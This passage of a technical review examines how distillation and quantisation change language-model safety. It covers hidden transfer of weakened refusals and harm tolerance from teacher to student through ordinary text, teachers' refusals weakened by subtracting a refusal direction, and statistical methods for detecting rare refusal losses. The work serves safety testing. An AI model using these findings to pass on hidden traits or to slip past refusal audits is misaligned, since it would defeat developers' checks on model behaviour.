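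In this case, the text didn't mention bears, but the teacher still gave words like "bear" a higher probability than an ordinary model would, and the student copied that. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, removing 43 animal-name tokens from the comparison sharply reduced transfer. Between two Pythia models of different sizes, removing them eliminated almost all transfer. So a developer who checks only the text may miss a trait that is fairly clear in the probabilities.

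### How much of a weakened refusal reaches the student

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured the transfer of a safety behaviour. They weakened a teacher's refusals by subtracting a multiple of its refusal direction from its activations, then recorded its answers to harmless prompts, up to 1,000 of them. The student was a fresh copy of the same model with its refusals intact. A control student trained on answers to the same prompts from the unaltered teacher. The transfer ratio is

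τ = (student − control student) / (weakened teacher − unaltered teacher)

where each term is the percentage of 100 harmful prompts that the model answered unsafely. A ratio of 0 means that none of the teacher's change reached the student, and 1 means that all of it did.

| Multiple subtracted | Llama-2-7B teacher | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Llama student | Qwen student | Llama τ | Qwen τ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
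| None (control) | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

For Qwen in the last row, τ is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61. Llama's refusals declined little until its teacher had lost nearly all of its own, while Qwen's declined steadily. The control students stayed close to their teachers, so training on harmless answers does not by itself explain the loss.

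The control does not rule out every other explanation. Subtracting any large vector might distort the teacher's answers, and training on distorted text might itself weaken refusals. König and colleagues did not test random directions, and 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were degenerate at the strongest setting. The Qwen teacher's outputs were not degenerate, which makes its results more convincing. The answers may also have differed visibly, for example by containing fewer warnings, in which case the transfer was not entirely subliminal.

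### Imprinting through correct answers

The next experiment is closer to how companies use distillation, because the teachers answered ordinary questions and most of the students came from other developers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, one to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and the other to avoid it. Both versions and the original then answered science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version could answer correctly, so the transfer sets covered identical questions and contained no harmful requests or refusals.

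They tested the students on ManagerBench, in which a model must choose between pursuing an operational goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. These are the shares of harmful options avoided by the teachers and by the two students that differed most.

| Version of the teacher | Teacher itself | Qwen2.5-7B student | Granite-4.1-8B student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm-accepting | 24.9% | 31.0% | 28.1% |
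| Original | 50.6% | 45.6% | 44.7% |
| Harm-avoiding | 56.3% | 58.7% | 51.5% |

The gap between the Granite students was about three quarters as large as the gap between their teachers. A third student, from Mistral, showed the same ordering. Transfer from a Mistral teacher was weaker, and it nearly vanished when the student was Granite.

The choice of teacher had no consistent effect on how often students refused harmful requests, which is unsurprising because the teachers' own refusal rates did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore could not test whether a tendency to refuse passes from teacher to student through correct answers, although it shows that an attitude to risk can.

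Much of the signal came from the about 2% of positions where the two teachers would have chosen different tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Excluding these positions from training reduced the gap from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite and from 27.7 to 19.6 for Qwen2.5. Excluding the same number of random positions did not reduce the gap. A difference also remained in every pairing after a third model paraphrased the answers.

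Later safety training did not remove the effect. Tang and Yen used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, on students of the harm-accepting and original teachers. All the students became more careful. The gap between the two Granite students shrank from 16.6 to 7.0 points, but the gap for Qwen2.5 only shrank from 14.6 to 12.8. Still, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher ended up avoiding 65.5% of harmful options, more than the original teacher's student had before the training. Training the students to imitate written answers from a safety dataset instead made every student avoid less than 8% of harmful options and comply with far more harmful requests.

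### What a fresh student leaves behind

Distillation can also fail to pass on something the teacher still has. Unlearning usually suppresses knowledge without erasing it, so rounding or a little further training can bring it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether the suppressed knowledge survives distillation.

Lee and colleagues first trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched those outputs almost perfectly, so neither showed any ability in Korean. But when the researchers trained both students on Korean text, the one that had started from the bilingual weights learned quickly, while the other was about as slow as the English-only model.

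The result was similar when the teacher was a bilingual model that had unlearned Korean. A fresh student distilled from it picked up English, but learned Korean much more slowly than the teacher relearned it. The same happened with suppressed multiplication and division, although one unlearning method gave weaker results.

This is compatible with subliminal learning. The harm-accepting teacher's attitude changed some of its words in ordinary answers, whereas unlearning had removed most signs of Korean from the outputs. A student with random weights also lacks the shared structure that could turn a faint trace into the original ability. By the same reasoning, such a student could fail to learn a refusal that hardly affects the teacher's answers to the transfer set, though Lee and colleagues did not test this.

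*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports a similar effect in a simpler experiment. The teachers were image classifiers trained to read digits and recognise clothes, then to confuse trousers with sandals. The students started from the teachers' earlier weights but copied only the outputs for digits. Two convolutional networks passed on essentially none of the confusion, a small network of a simpler kind passed on about 41%, and a quantum network passed on 95%. Networks passed on more of the confusion when more of the relevant weight change showed in their digit outputs. Even when student and teacher share starting weights, a trait may not transfer if the outputs the student copies barely depend on it.

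Starting from random weights takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried mixing noise into the unlearned model's weights and then repairing the damage by distillation. More noise made the knowledge harder to recover but took more training to repair. On a 2-billion-weight Gemma model, the method lowered the score on a general knowledge test by nearly 5 points.

### Passing on safety learned in pretraining

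Developers can also use distillation to transfer safety on purpose. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), Shang, Zhang and colleagues tried to pass the durable refusals of SafeLM-1.7B to SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model of the same size. SafeLM's developers had rewritten risky web pages as safer text, refusals and educational articles before its main training. Models trained this way tend to keep their refusals when someone later trains them on another task, but SafeLM scores poorly on general tests. All the models below also had conventional safety training. The figures are average rates of harmful replies on four tests, before and after further training on school mathematics.

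| Model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SafeLM, the safety-pretrained model | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| SmolLM2 without distillation | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| SmolLM2, distilled on the teacher's text | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| SmolLM2, distilled on its own text | 0.2% | 5.2% |

Only on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own text, passed on much of the durability. The on-policy student also kept its general ability, averaging 48.2% on four tests against SafeLM's 27.4%. The two distilled students looked equally safe before the mathematics training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the text, because the two forms of distillation also used different loss formulas.

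Larger Llama students gained less. After the mathematics training, the harmful reply rate of the student with 8 billion weights rose to 11.9%, compared with 16.7% for the version without distillation. SmolLM2's advantage disappeared when at least 20% of the later training data was harmful. The transfer set consisted of safety material, so this was not subliminal learning.

Shang and colleagues also distilled a teacher that had never seen hazardous biology into a student that had. After mathematics training, the student's score on a biology hazard test rose by less than one point, compared with eight points for a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning. This result calls for caution because mathematics training is a much easier test than training on the forgotten subject itself. Lee and colleagues used the harder test, and their student whose starting weights already contained the knowledge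 relearned it quickly.

### No counterpart in an audio codec

An audio codec does nothing like this. If an encoder removes a faint castanet from one recording, playing violin music will not restore it, and playing one file does not change how the decoder plays the next. The inaudible codes that publishers hide in recordings are a slightly closer comparison, since they too survive in seemingly unrelated material. But publishers have to add these codes deliberately, and the codes do not alter the player.

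Training changes the weights a student uses for every later prompt, so training on a list of numbers can affect its answers about animals or crime. A distilled student may also gain traits, such as a tolerance for harm that appeared in neither the student before distillation nor the text of its transfer set, whereas the comparison with audio leads us to look for what compression removed.

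## Testing a compressed model for rare losses

A compressed copy can behave differently from the original even when its average scores stay the same, so checking whether it still refuses an unusual request requires a direct test. Rarer failures require more prompts to detect, and the judge's mistakes matter more.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a copy refuses all 500 harmful requests in a test. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)^500. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, which is roughly the highest failure rate still compatible with the result. For *n* trials it is

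*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures in a million similar requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | up to 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | up to 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | up to 10 |

To bound a model's failure rate at 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 trials with no failures. Comparing two such rates takes more trials. If the original model fails once in 100,000 requests and the compressed copy fails three times, on different requests, the tester needs roughly 700,000 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's simulations of deployment also lose precision when events are rare enough.

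The bound applies only to requests like those in the test and to replies generated in the same way. Many tests generate one reply per request by always picking the most likely token, whereas chat services usually pick tokens at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five chat models on 313 plainly harmful requests. With one reply each, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random replies to each request, it had answered 74.0% harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

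Angell and colleagues reduce the number of replies needed by importance sampling. They push the model's activations away from refusing, so that harmful replies become common, and then weight each reply by

(probability that the unaltered model writes it) / (probability that the altered model writes it)

Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and the unaltered model is a thousandth as likely to write each of them. The estimated rate for the unaltered model is 50 · 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. In tests, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many replies. The estimate can be too low if the altered model seldom writes some kind of harmful reply that the unaltered model writes. Harmless changes to the wording of a request also changed the probability of a harmful reply by orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording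 may not hold for another.

### Giving both models the same prompts

A tester can detect smaller changes by giving each prompt to both the original model and the compressed copy. Here are made-up results for 400 jailbreak prompts.

| | Copy refuses | Copy complies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original refuses | 340 | 12 |
| Original complies | 4 | 44 |

The original complies with 48 prompts and the copy with 56, a net shift of 2 percentage points. McNemar's test uses only the 16 flips. If compression had no net effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, would then be 2 · 2,517/65,536, so *p* is about 0.08, which is weak evidence of a change. An unpaired test comparing 48 out of 400 with 56 out of 400 would give a *p* of about 0.4.

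With twice as many prompts and the same proportions, the flips would be 24 against 8 and *p* would be about 0.007. But if there are fewer than six flips, *p* cannot fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, even if they all go the same way. So if only four of the 400 prompts call for the behaviour, this test cannot show its loss.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided version, which tests only whether the copy is worse and would give a *p* of 0.04 here. A one-sided test is reasonable for exam questions, but a copy that refuses more harmless requests has also become worse, so a test of refusals should usually be two-sided.

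With enough items, the paired test can detect very small losses. Kübler and colleagues used about 25,000 benchmark questions and found that storing Llama-3.1-8B's key–value cache at 8 bits lowered accuracy by 0.79 points (*p* ≈ 0.00002). This flipped the score on 9.0% of questions. Another 8-bit version of the model flipped 8.7% without changing accuracy, so the number of flips alone would not have distinguished the two.

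Failing to find a difference does not show that the models are equivalent. For that, the tester has to state in advance how large a shift would be acceptable, then check that the whole 90% interval for the shift lies within that margin. If a share *f* of prompts flip and the margin is *m*, the formula in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of success:

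*n* ≈ 6.2 · *f*/*m*²

This assumes that the true shift is zero. If 4% of prompts flip, as in the example, a 2-point margin requires about 620 prompts and a 1-point margin about 2,500. If 18.5% flip, as in Kaya's test of Llama-3.2-3B with a forced start, a 2-point margin requires about 2,900. Kaya had 562 prompts and used a 5-point margin, which the 4-bit copies of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B both met. But a 5-point shift could still mean 50,000 extra harmful replies per million such requests.

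Published claims rarely meet this standard. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found that none stated a margin in advance. The data could neither establish equivalence within 2 points nor show a difference in about 70% of 1,398 comparisons from an older public leaderboard and 78% of 309 from a more recent set.

### An 8-bit copy as a baseline

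Quantisation does not cause every flip. Kübler and colleagues ran the same 16-bit model twice with the same command, and 1.3% of its scores changed. Changing the hardware or the software that ran the model changed up to 2.8% of them. This happens because computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly.

Kaya's setup did not have this problem. For each of two models, rerunning the original gave exactly the same text for all 100 prompts checked. The flips in the 8-bit copies probably began when a tiny change in the weights altered an early token, which can change the rest of the reply.

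To use an 8-bit copy as a baseline, the tester runs it on the same prompts, with the same software and judge. If 8 of its responses flip towards compliance and 7 flip away, then 16 flips in the 4-bit copy are unremarkable, and only their split, 12 towards compliance and 4 away, suggests a real effect. Comparing the 4-bit and 8-bit copies directly, prompt by prompt, is a useful further check.

The baseline is imperfect because 8-bit rounding can also shift behaviour slightly. One 8-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks 2.8 points less often than the original, but the difference was not significant after Kaya corrected for the number of tests.

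Software can have larger effects than rounding. In Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 136*, a model refused 92.5% of jailbreak prompts when it ran in Ollama but 50.0% as a 16-bit model in other software. The report attributes the gap mainly to the markers and settings that each program adds to a conversation. Kübler and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 57% to 18% in a 4-bit copy of a 70-billion-weight Llama model. The drop was much smaller in other software, so they suspected a bug. Blaming quantisation for either result would probably have been a mistake.

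### Correcting for many subgroups

A rare loss may affect only one language or one kind of request, which is a reason to test subgroups separately. But if a tester checks 20 independent subgroups at a significance threshold of 0.05 and the model has lost nothing, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

Holm's method, which Kaya uses, limits that chance to 5% overall. The tester sorts the *p*-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first that misses its threshold. These strict thresholds make losses hard to detect in small subgroups. A *p*-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, requires at least ten flips, even if they all go in the same direction. In a subgroup of 40 prompts, ten flips are a shift of 25 percentage points.

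Kübler and colleagues also describe a test based on the subgroup with the largest drop relative to its noise. Their program simulates how large that drop would be if each flip were equally likely to be a gain or a loss. In their simulations, this test worked best when only one task had got worse, and pooling all the flips worked best when every task had got worse.

A tester can also search many subgroups with one set of prompts and then test the most suspicious one on new prompts. The second test needs no correction for the search, and it guards against overestimating the effect. For example, the rise in compliance that Kaya first saw in Qwen3-4B shrank by more than half on new prompts.

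### Choosing prompts that are likely to change

A random sample of ordinary conversations contains few prompts that could reveal a rare loss. A tester can instead stratify the prompts, dividing them into groups by features such as the people they mention, the language or the length of the conversation, and test enough from each group. However, the groups quickly become small. If a tester spreads 500 prompts evenly over five languages and four conversation lengths, each combination gets 25, and finding no failures among those 25 still leaves an upper bound of 11% on the failure rate for that combination.

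Ferrara recommends including long open-ended answers in more than one language, which take longer to judge but can reveal stereotypes that multiple-choice tests miss.

The tester can also favour prompts on which the original has a small margin. Suppose 500 of 10,000 prompts have small margins. The tester runs all 500, plus a random 500 of the other 9,500, and finds 60 flips in the first group and one in the second. Each prompt sampled from the second group represents 19, so the estimated total is 60 + 19 = 79 flips, or 0.79%. Without this weighting, 61 flips in 1,000 tests would look like a rate of 6.1%. A simple random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 50 of the small-margin prompts and about eight flips.

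Margins are difficult to measure for long answers, so Kübler and colleagues looked for unstable answers instead. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on about 12,000 exam questions ten times, with slightly random token choices, and 5,604 questions got the same score every time. Removing those questions nearly halved the test but kept 86% of the flips that a 4-bit copy produced.

Dropping the stable prompts is risky in a search for rare losses. The other 14% of the flips were on questions where the original model had seemed completely stable, and a refusal that the original never gets wrong is the kind a tester would least want to lose. Testing fewer of the stable prompts is safer than dropping them all.

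### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how a model will behave on far more prompts than anyone can test. They do not wait for a failure. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a random reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

For the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ is often close to a straight line:

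ln(share of prompts above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer prompts. Along this line, −ln *p* falls to the same fraction of its previous value each time prompts become ten times rarer. That fraction is 0.75 in this made-up example.

| How rare the prompt is | −ln *p* | Chance of a harmful reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
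| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.9 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling whole replies takes a lot of compute. The largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test, with far fewer requests than the billions a popular service receives.

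The method assumes that the tested prompts come from the same distribution as the later ones, that the line stays straight, and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that fail worst. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply began with an offensive word. The method's forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, chosen because its error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low even though it covered only about eight times as many prompts as the test.

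Two literature searches in late 2026 found no study that applied this method to compressed models. An experimenter could use the same prompts to forecast the failure rates of the original model and its compressed copy. Errors of up to a factor of ten would hide a doubling of the failure rate, unless the errors in the two forecasts largely cancelled out, which nobody seems to have checked. The forecast would also miss the loss if quantisation weakened refusals only in a language that the test left out.

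Eshra and colleagues use another method that needs only the model's replies. Their program generates random prompts, keeps those with the worst replies, varies them and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth twice, and 30% of the final set exceed the chosen severity, the estimated probability is 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.3, or 0.3%. The method can produce an estimate from as few as 200 replies. However, they tested it on overlong and repetitive replies, not on refusals, and the prompts are artificial strings of tokens. They warn that the results do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

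### Screening by refusal wording

Testing every copy thoroughly is expensive, so Kadadekar proposes a quick screen based on how the wording of refusals changes. The Refusal Template Stability Index compares a copy with its original on four features:

- the share of refusals that use the most common opening
- the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals
- how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings
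- the average length of a refusal

A program scales each change to between 0 and 1, and the index is the weighted sum of these scaled changes. A copy that scores 0.10 or more should get a full safety test. The GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, which lost the most refusals, scored 0.43. The share of its refusals that used the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points, and its average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

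The index flagged 22 of Kadadekar's 45 compressed copies, including all ten that had lost many refusals while their quality scores stayed stable. But Kadadekar set the weights and the cut-off using the same 45 copies. Refitting the weights with each copy left out in turn gave the same result, but this check kept the four features and the cut-off fixed. With only ten such copies, the data are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%.

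Simpler screens did almost as well on these copies. Counting different openings alone caught nine of the ten dangerous copies. All ten used AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S or Q2_K, so flagging those four formats would have caught them all and sent 23 copies for testing, one more than the index did. That rule also comes from looking at the results, so neither result shows how a screen would perform on new models. Kadadekar looked for public data to check the index against but found none in a suitable form.

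Calculating the index also takes most of the work needed to measure the loss directly. A tester has to run harmful requests through the copy and collect the refusals, and a direct measurement would then need only a good judge to read the replies.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. Of 10,000 replies from each model, 10 of the original's are harmful and 20 of the compressed copy's are. The judge flags about 209 replies from the original and 218 from the copy, so the flagged count rises by only 4% when the failures double. A person could read the flagged replies and remove the false alarms, but would still need to check a sample of the others to estimate how many failures the judge missed.

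Random labelling mistakes also create apparent flips. If a judge mislabels 2% of replies at random, about 16 of 400 prompts will seem to flip even when both models behave identically, which is as many as in the McNemar's test example.

Collecting more prompts will not remove systematic mistakes. Kaya's judge often passed replies that the length limit had cut off. It found harm in 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start replies, but by Kaya's own labels, the figure was 38.3%.

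Reliability also varies with the task. Kadadekar's two judges agreed on 98.0% of answers to BBQ but only 73.8% of answers to TruthfulQA, so a change of two or three points in truthfulness could easily depend on which judge the tester uses. Pattern matching can be less reliable than a judge. For one 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, the two methods gave refusal rates 65 points apart. Scores can be unreliable even when questions have exact answers. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applying a different rule for finding the final answer to the same model text raised the mathematics score from 23.2% to 56.6%.

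### The precision that developers report testing

A safety result is most useful when it is reported with the version of the model tested. OpenAI does this for its open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to the *gpt-oss* documentation, OpenAI finished training them with the weights of their specialised subnetworks in the 4-bit format MXFP4, and ran all its evaluations in that format.

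Those evaluations included tests for dangerous abilities, and the *gpt-oss model card* reports that the larger model did not reach OpenAI's indicative thresholds for high capability. NVIDIA lists scores for how well the two models avoid disallowed content, and the lowest is 0.947 out of 1. People who run the files as released therefore get the precision that OpenAI tested, but these evaluations did not cover copies converted to another format.

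OpenAI was less specific about o1, an earlier model that it runs on its own servers. The *o1 system card* (2024) warned that results for the version in use might vary slightly with system updates, "final parameters", the system prompt and other factors. A reader cannot tell from that warning whether the version in use had the same precision as the tested one.

Ferrara recommends that every evaluation record the precision and configuration of the model tested. A hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the files, would identify the model more exactly than a label such as "4-bit". Kaya uses hashes to identify the original weights. If a developer published the hash of each version it had tested, users could check whether their copy was a tested version.

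## Compression methods that try to keep safety behaviour

If compression weakens refusals because the compressor's objective ignores them, adding them to the objective should help. Several research groups have tried this, and most report gains. But a repair can also work for other reasons, such as extra bits or extra training, so a fair test needs a control that makes the same change without the safety content. Q4_K_M has no safety objective, yet it caused no clear net change in refusals in either case Kaya tested. A single repaired copy can also do well by luck, since Kaya's randomised errors moved one model's compliance by up to 7.3 points.

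### A loss that uses the base model as a warning

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, changed what the quantiser tries to preserve. They rounded activations as well as weights to 4 bits, which is harsher than rounding the weights alone. Before rounding, their method multiplies each weight matrix by another matrix and applies the inverse to the activations. At full precision the two cancel, but a well-chosen pair makes the numbers easier to round. The method chooses the pair by minimising

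KL(chat, quantised) − 0.75 · KL(base, quantised)

where KL(*p*, *q*) is the distillation loss Σ *p* · log(*p*/*q*). This pulls the quantised copy towards the original chat model and pushes it away from the base model, which has had no chat training. The pull covers the chat model's 500 most likely tokens, and the push covers the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models differ most. The calibration text was 128 samples of Wikipedia articles, so it contained no set of harmful requests.

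Wee and colleagues also ran the same method with three ordinary losses, which serve as good controls. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Version | SafetyBench | MMLU | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit chat model | 62.6 | 68.3 | 7.23 |
| 4-bit, squared error in the outputs | 57.2 | 62.2 | 8.37 |
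| 4-bit, all token probabilities | 58.0 | 62.3 | 8.28 |
| 4-bit, most likely tokens only | 57.5 | 62.8 | 8.29 |
| 4-bit, with the push away from the base model | 60.1 | 62.7 | 8.41 |

The push recovered about half of the lost safety score while barely reducing general knowledge. However, Wee and colleagues chose the factor of 0.75 after seeing these scores. With the four other factors they tried, the safety score was between 58.1 and 59.0, hardly better than with the best ordinary loss. On Qwen2-7B, the method scored only 0.3 points higher than the next-best method.

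SafetyBench is also an odd proxy for refusal. On its questions about offensive content, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.4 and the chat version 56.8, so moving away from the base model does not always improve the score. Wee and colleagues also report that their 4-bit copy of Qwen2-7B resisted harmful requests better than the other 4-bit copies.

The loss can favour a copy that differs from the base model more than the chat model does. Suppose the chat model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the base model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. A copy that matches the chat model exactly has a loss of −0.44, but a copy with 0.9 and 0.1 has a lower, and so better, loss of −0.73. Wee and colleagues state that an exact match minimises a closely related loss, but the same example contradicts this. The method may therefore exaggerate whatever the model learned in chat training, including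 any over-refusal, which they did not evaluate.

### Keeping chosen weights at 16 bits

Another approach is to find the weights that matter most for safety and leave them unrounded. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, give each weight the score

*I*(safety) − β · *I*(general)

where *I* is the average squared gradient, a measure of how strongly the model's loss on some text responds to that weight. The safety text comes from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and the general text from Dolly's harmless instructions. A similar score for bias uses sentences with a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped ending. The method adds the two scores, keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4.

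The subtraction can give a lower score to a weight that matters more for safety. With β = 1, a weight with a safety sensitivity of 4 and a general sensitivity of 1 scores 3. A weight with a safety sensitivity of 6 and a general sensitivity of 9 scores −3, so the method may round it.

Al Hakim and colleagues report that the method limits the damage to both bias and safety. Some of that damage was small to begin with. The combined score on the stereotype test StereoSet improved in eight of their 15 comparisons and fell in seven, although they conclude that quantisation consistently worsens fairness. In a control that inverted the scores used to choose which weights to protect, the combined StereoSet score fell by 1.95 points, compared with 0.81 for plain AWQ. This suggests that the choice of weights matters, but protecting a random set of the same size would better test whether the method identifies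 the right ones.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried a similar idea on Llama-2-7B in *Q-resafe*, using an attack that varies how randomly the model picks its tokens. In the setting where AWQ did worst, the 16-bit original gave harmful answers to 25.1% of requests, the 4-bit AWQ copy to 42.4%, and a copy with its safety-critical weights left at 16 bits to 25.0%.

That looks like a complete repair, but it may have taken a lot of memory. Chen and colleagues select 60% of the weights by default. If they did so here, the copy averaged 0.6 · 16 + 0.4 · 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, and leaving a random 60% of the weights unrounded would also have removed most of the rounding error. They did not test a random selection. Lin and colleagues did when they developed AWQ, and found that protecting random channels did not lower perplexity.

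### Retraining the quantised copy

The main method in *Q-resafe* repairs a copy after quantisation:

1. Give the same prompts to the original model and the quantised copy.
2. Label the original's answer as the better one and the copy's as the worse one.
3. Find the weights that matter most for safety, scoring each by its size times its gradient.
4. Train the copy by preference optimisation to favour the better answers, changing only those weights.
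5. Round the changes to the copy's own format, and choose the weights again from time to time.

Chen and colleagues compared the result with three quantisation methods that also involve training, all of which used ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset. The table shows how often each copy of Llama-2-7B answered harmful requests. The original did so 0.3% of the time.

| Method | 4 bits | 8 bits |
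| --- | --- | --- |
| AQLM | 18.5% | 17.1% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 15.1% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 41.7% |
| Q-resafe | 1.8% | 1.6% |

The repair clearly worked, but rounding probably did not cause most of the damage. Rounding errors are much smaller at 8 bits than at 4, yet harmful answers were nearly as common at 8 bits. The training on ordinary conversations is a likelier cause, since such training also weakened refusals in Budathoki and colleagues' distillation experiments.

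The repair did not need harmful prompts either. Training the copy to prefer the original model's answers in ordinary conversations was enough to restore refusals, so the repair may have worked because it used comparisons with the original's whole replies, rather than because of any safety content. It did not reduce general ability, as the repaired copy scored 7.14 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 6.65 for the original.

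Choosing safety-critical weights mainly saved time:

| Share of weights the repair could change | Harmful requests answered | GPU-hours | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 0% | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |

The 42.2% in the last row is the result for the unrepaired copy, yet Chen and colleagues cite it as evidence that identifying the right weights is critical. Changing every weight, with no selection, gave the best results. Ordinary preference optimisation also matched Q-resafe at 2.4% when both repaired a QLoRA copy, though it took 3.8 GPU-hours and Q-resafe took 1.2. Chen and colleagues did not test a random 60% of the weights or measure over-refusal.

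### Harmful requests in the calibration data

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, put harmful requests directly into the calibration data. Their aim was to undo damage from fine-tuning, not from rounding. They started with a Llama-2-7B chat model that someone had fine-tuned on data containing 10% harmful examples, then did the following:

1. For each layer of the chat model before fine-tuning, find a boundary that separates its activations for harmful requests from those for harmless ones.
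2. Run 150 harmful and 50 harmless requests through the fine-tuned model.
3. Adjust the quantiser's scaling factors and clipping limits, layer by layer. For harmless requests, the quantised layer should reproduce the fine-tuned model's output. For harmful requests, its activations should move further onto the harmful side of the boundary.

The loss for a harmful request is log(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is positive on the harmful side of the boundary and grows with distance from it. The loss is 0.13 at *d* = 2 and 1.31 at *d* = −1, so reducing it moves the request towards the harmful side, where the model should recognise it as one to refuse.

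| Version | Harmful replies | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned model | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 8.7% | 47.8% |
| 4-bit weights, 16-bit activations | 13.6% | 45.4% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 2.9% | 28.4% |

The lowest rate of harmful replies is the least impressive result because, as Tan and colleagues point out, that model had become less coherent, and its MMLU score was close to the 25% expected from guessing. The 8-bit result is much better, and the method also worked on two other models. On Gemma-2-9B, it reduced harmful replies from 67.1% to 4.0% and lowered MMLU by 2.3 points.

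Tan and colleagues contradict themselves about whether they also quantised the fine-tuned model in the first row, but 8-bit rounding alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The harmful requests in the calibration data evidently mattered, because reducing their share from 75% to 50% raised harmful replies from 8.7% to 15.8%. This is good evidence that a quantiser can strengthen refusals when its loss includes them, but does not show that ordinary quantisation had weakened them. Tan and colleagues measured harmful replies and task accuracy, so they could have missed a model that had started to refuse alarming but harmless requests.

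### Refusals from a steered teacher

*SafeSteer* applies the same idea to distillation. The researchers make the teacher by adding the refusal direction to the activations of a copy of the student, which then refuses almost everything. They record its refusals of 160 harmless requests and find the 50 tokens that this steering most often makes more likely, such as "Sorry" and "illegal". The student then writes replies to 100 harmful requests and trains on the usual on-policy distillation loss, but only for those 50 tokens.

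The harmful replies below are averages over seven tests. The refusals are for 805 ordinary, harmless requests.

| Model | Harmful replies, before | After | Harmless requests refused, before | After | By the teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
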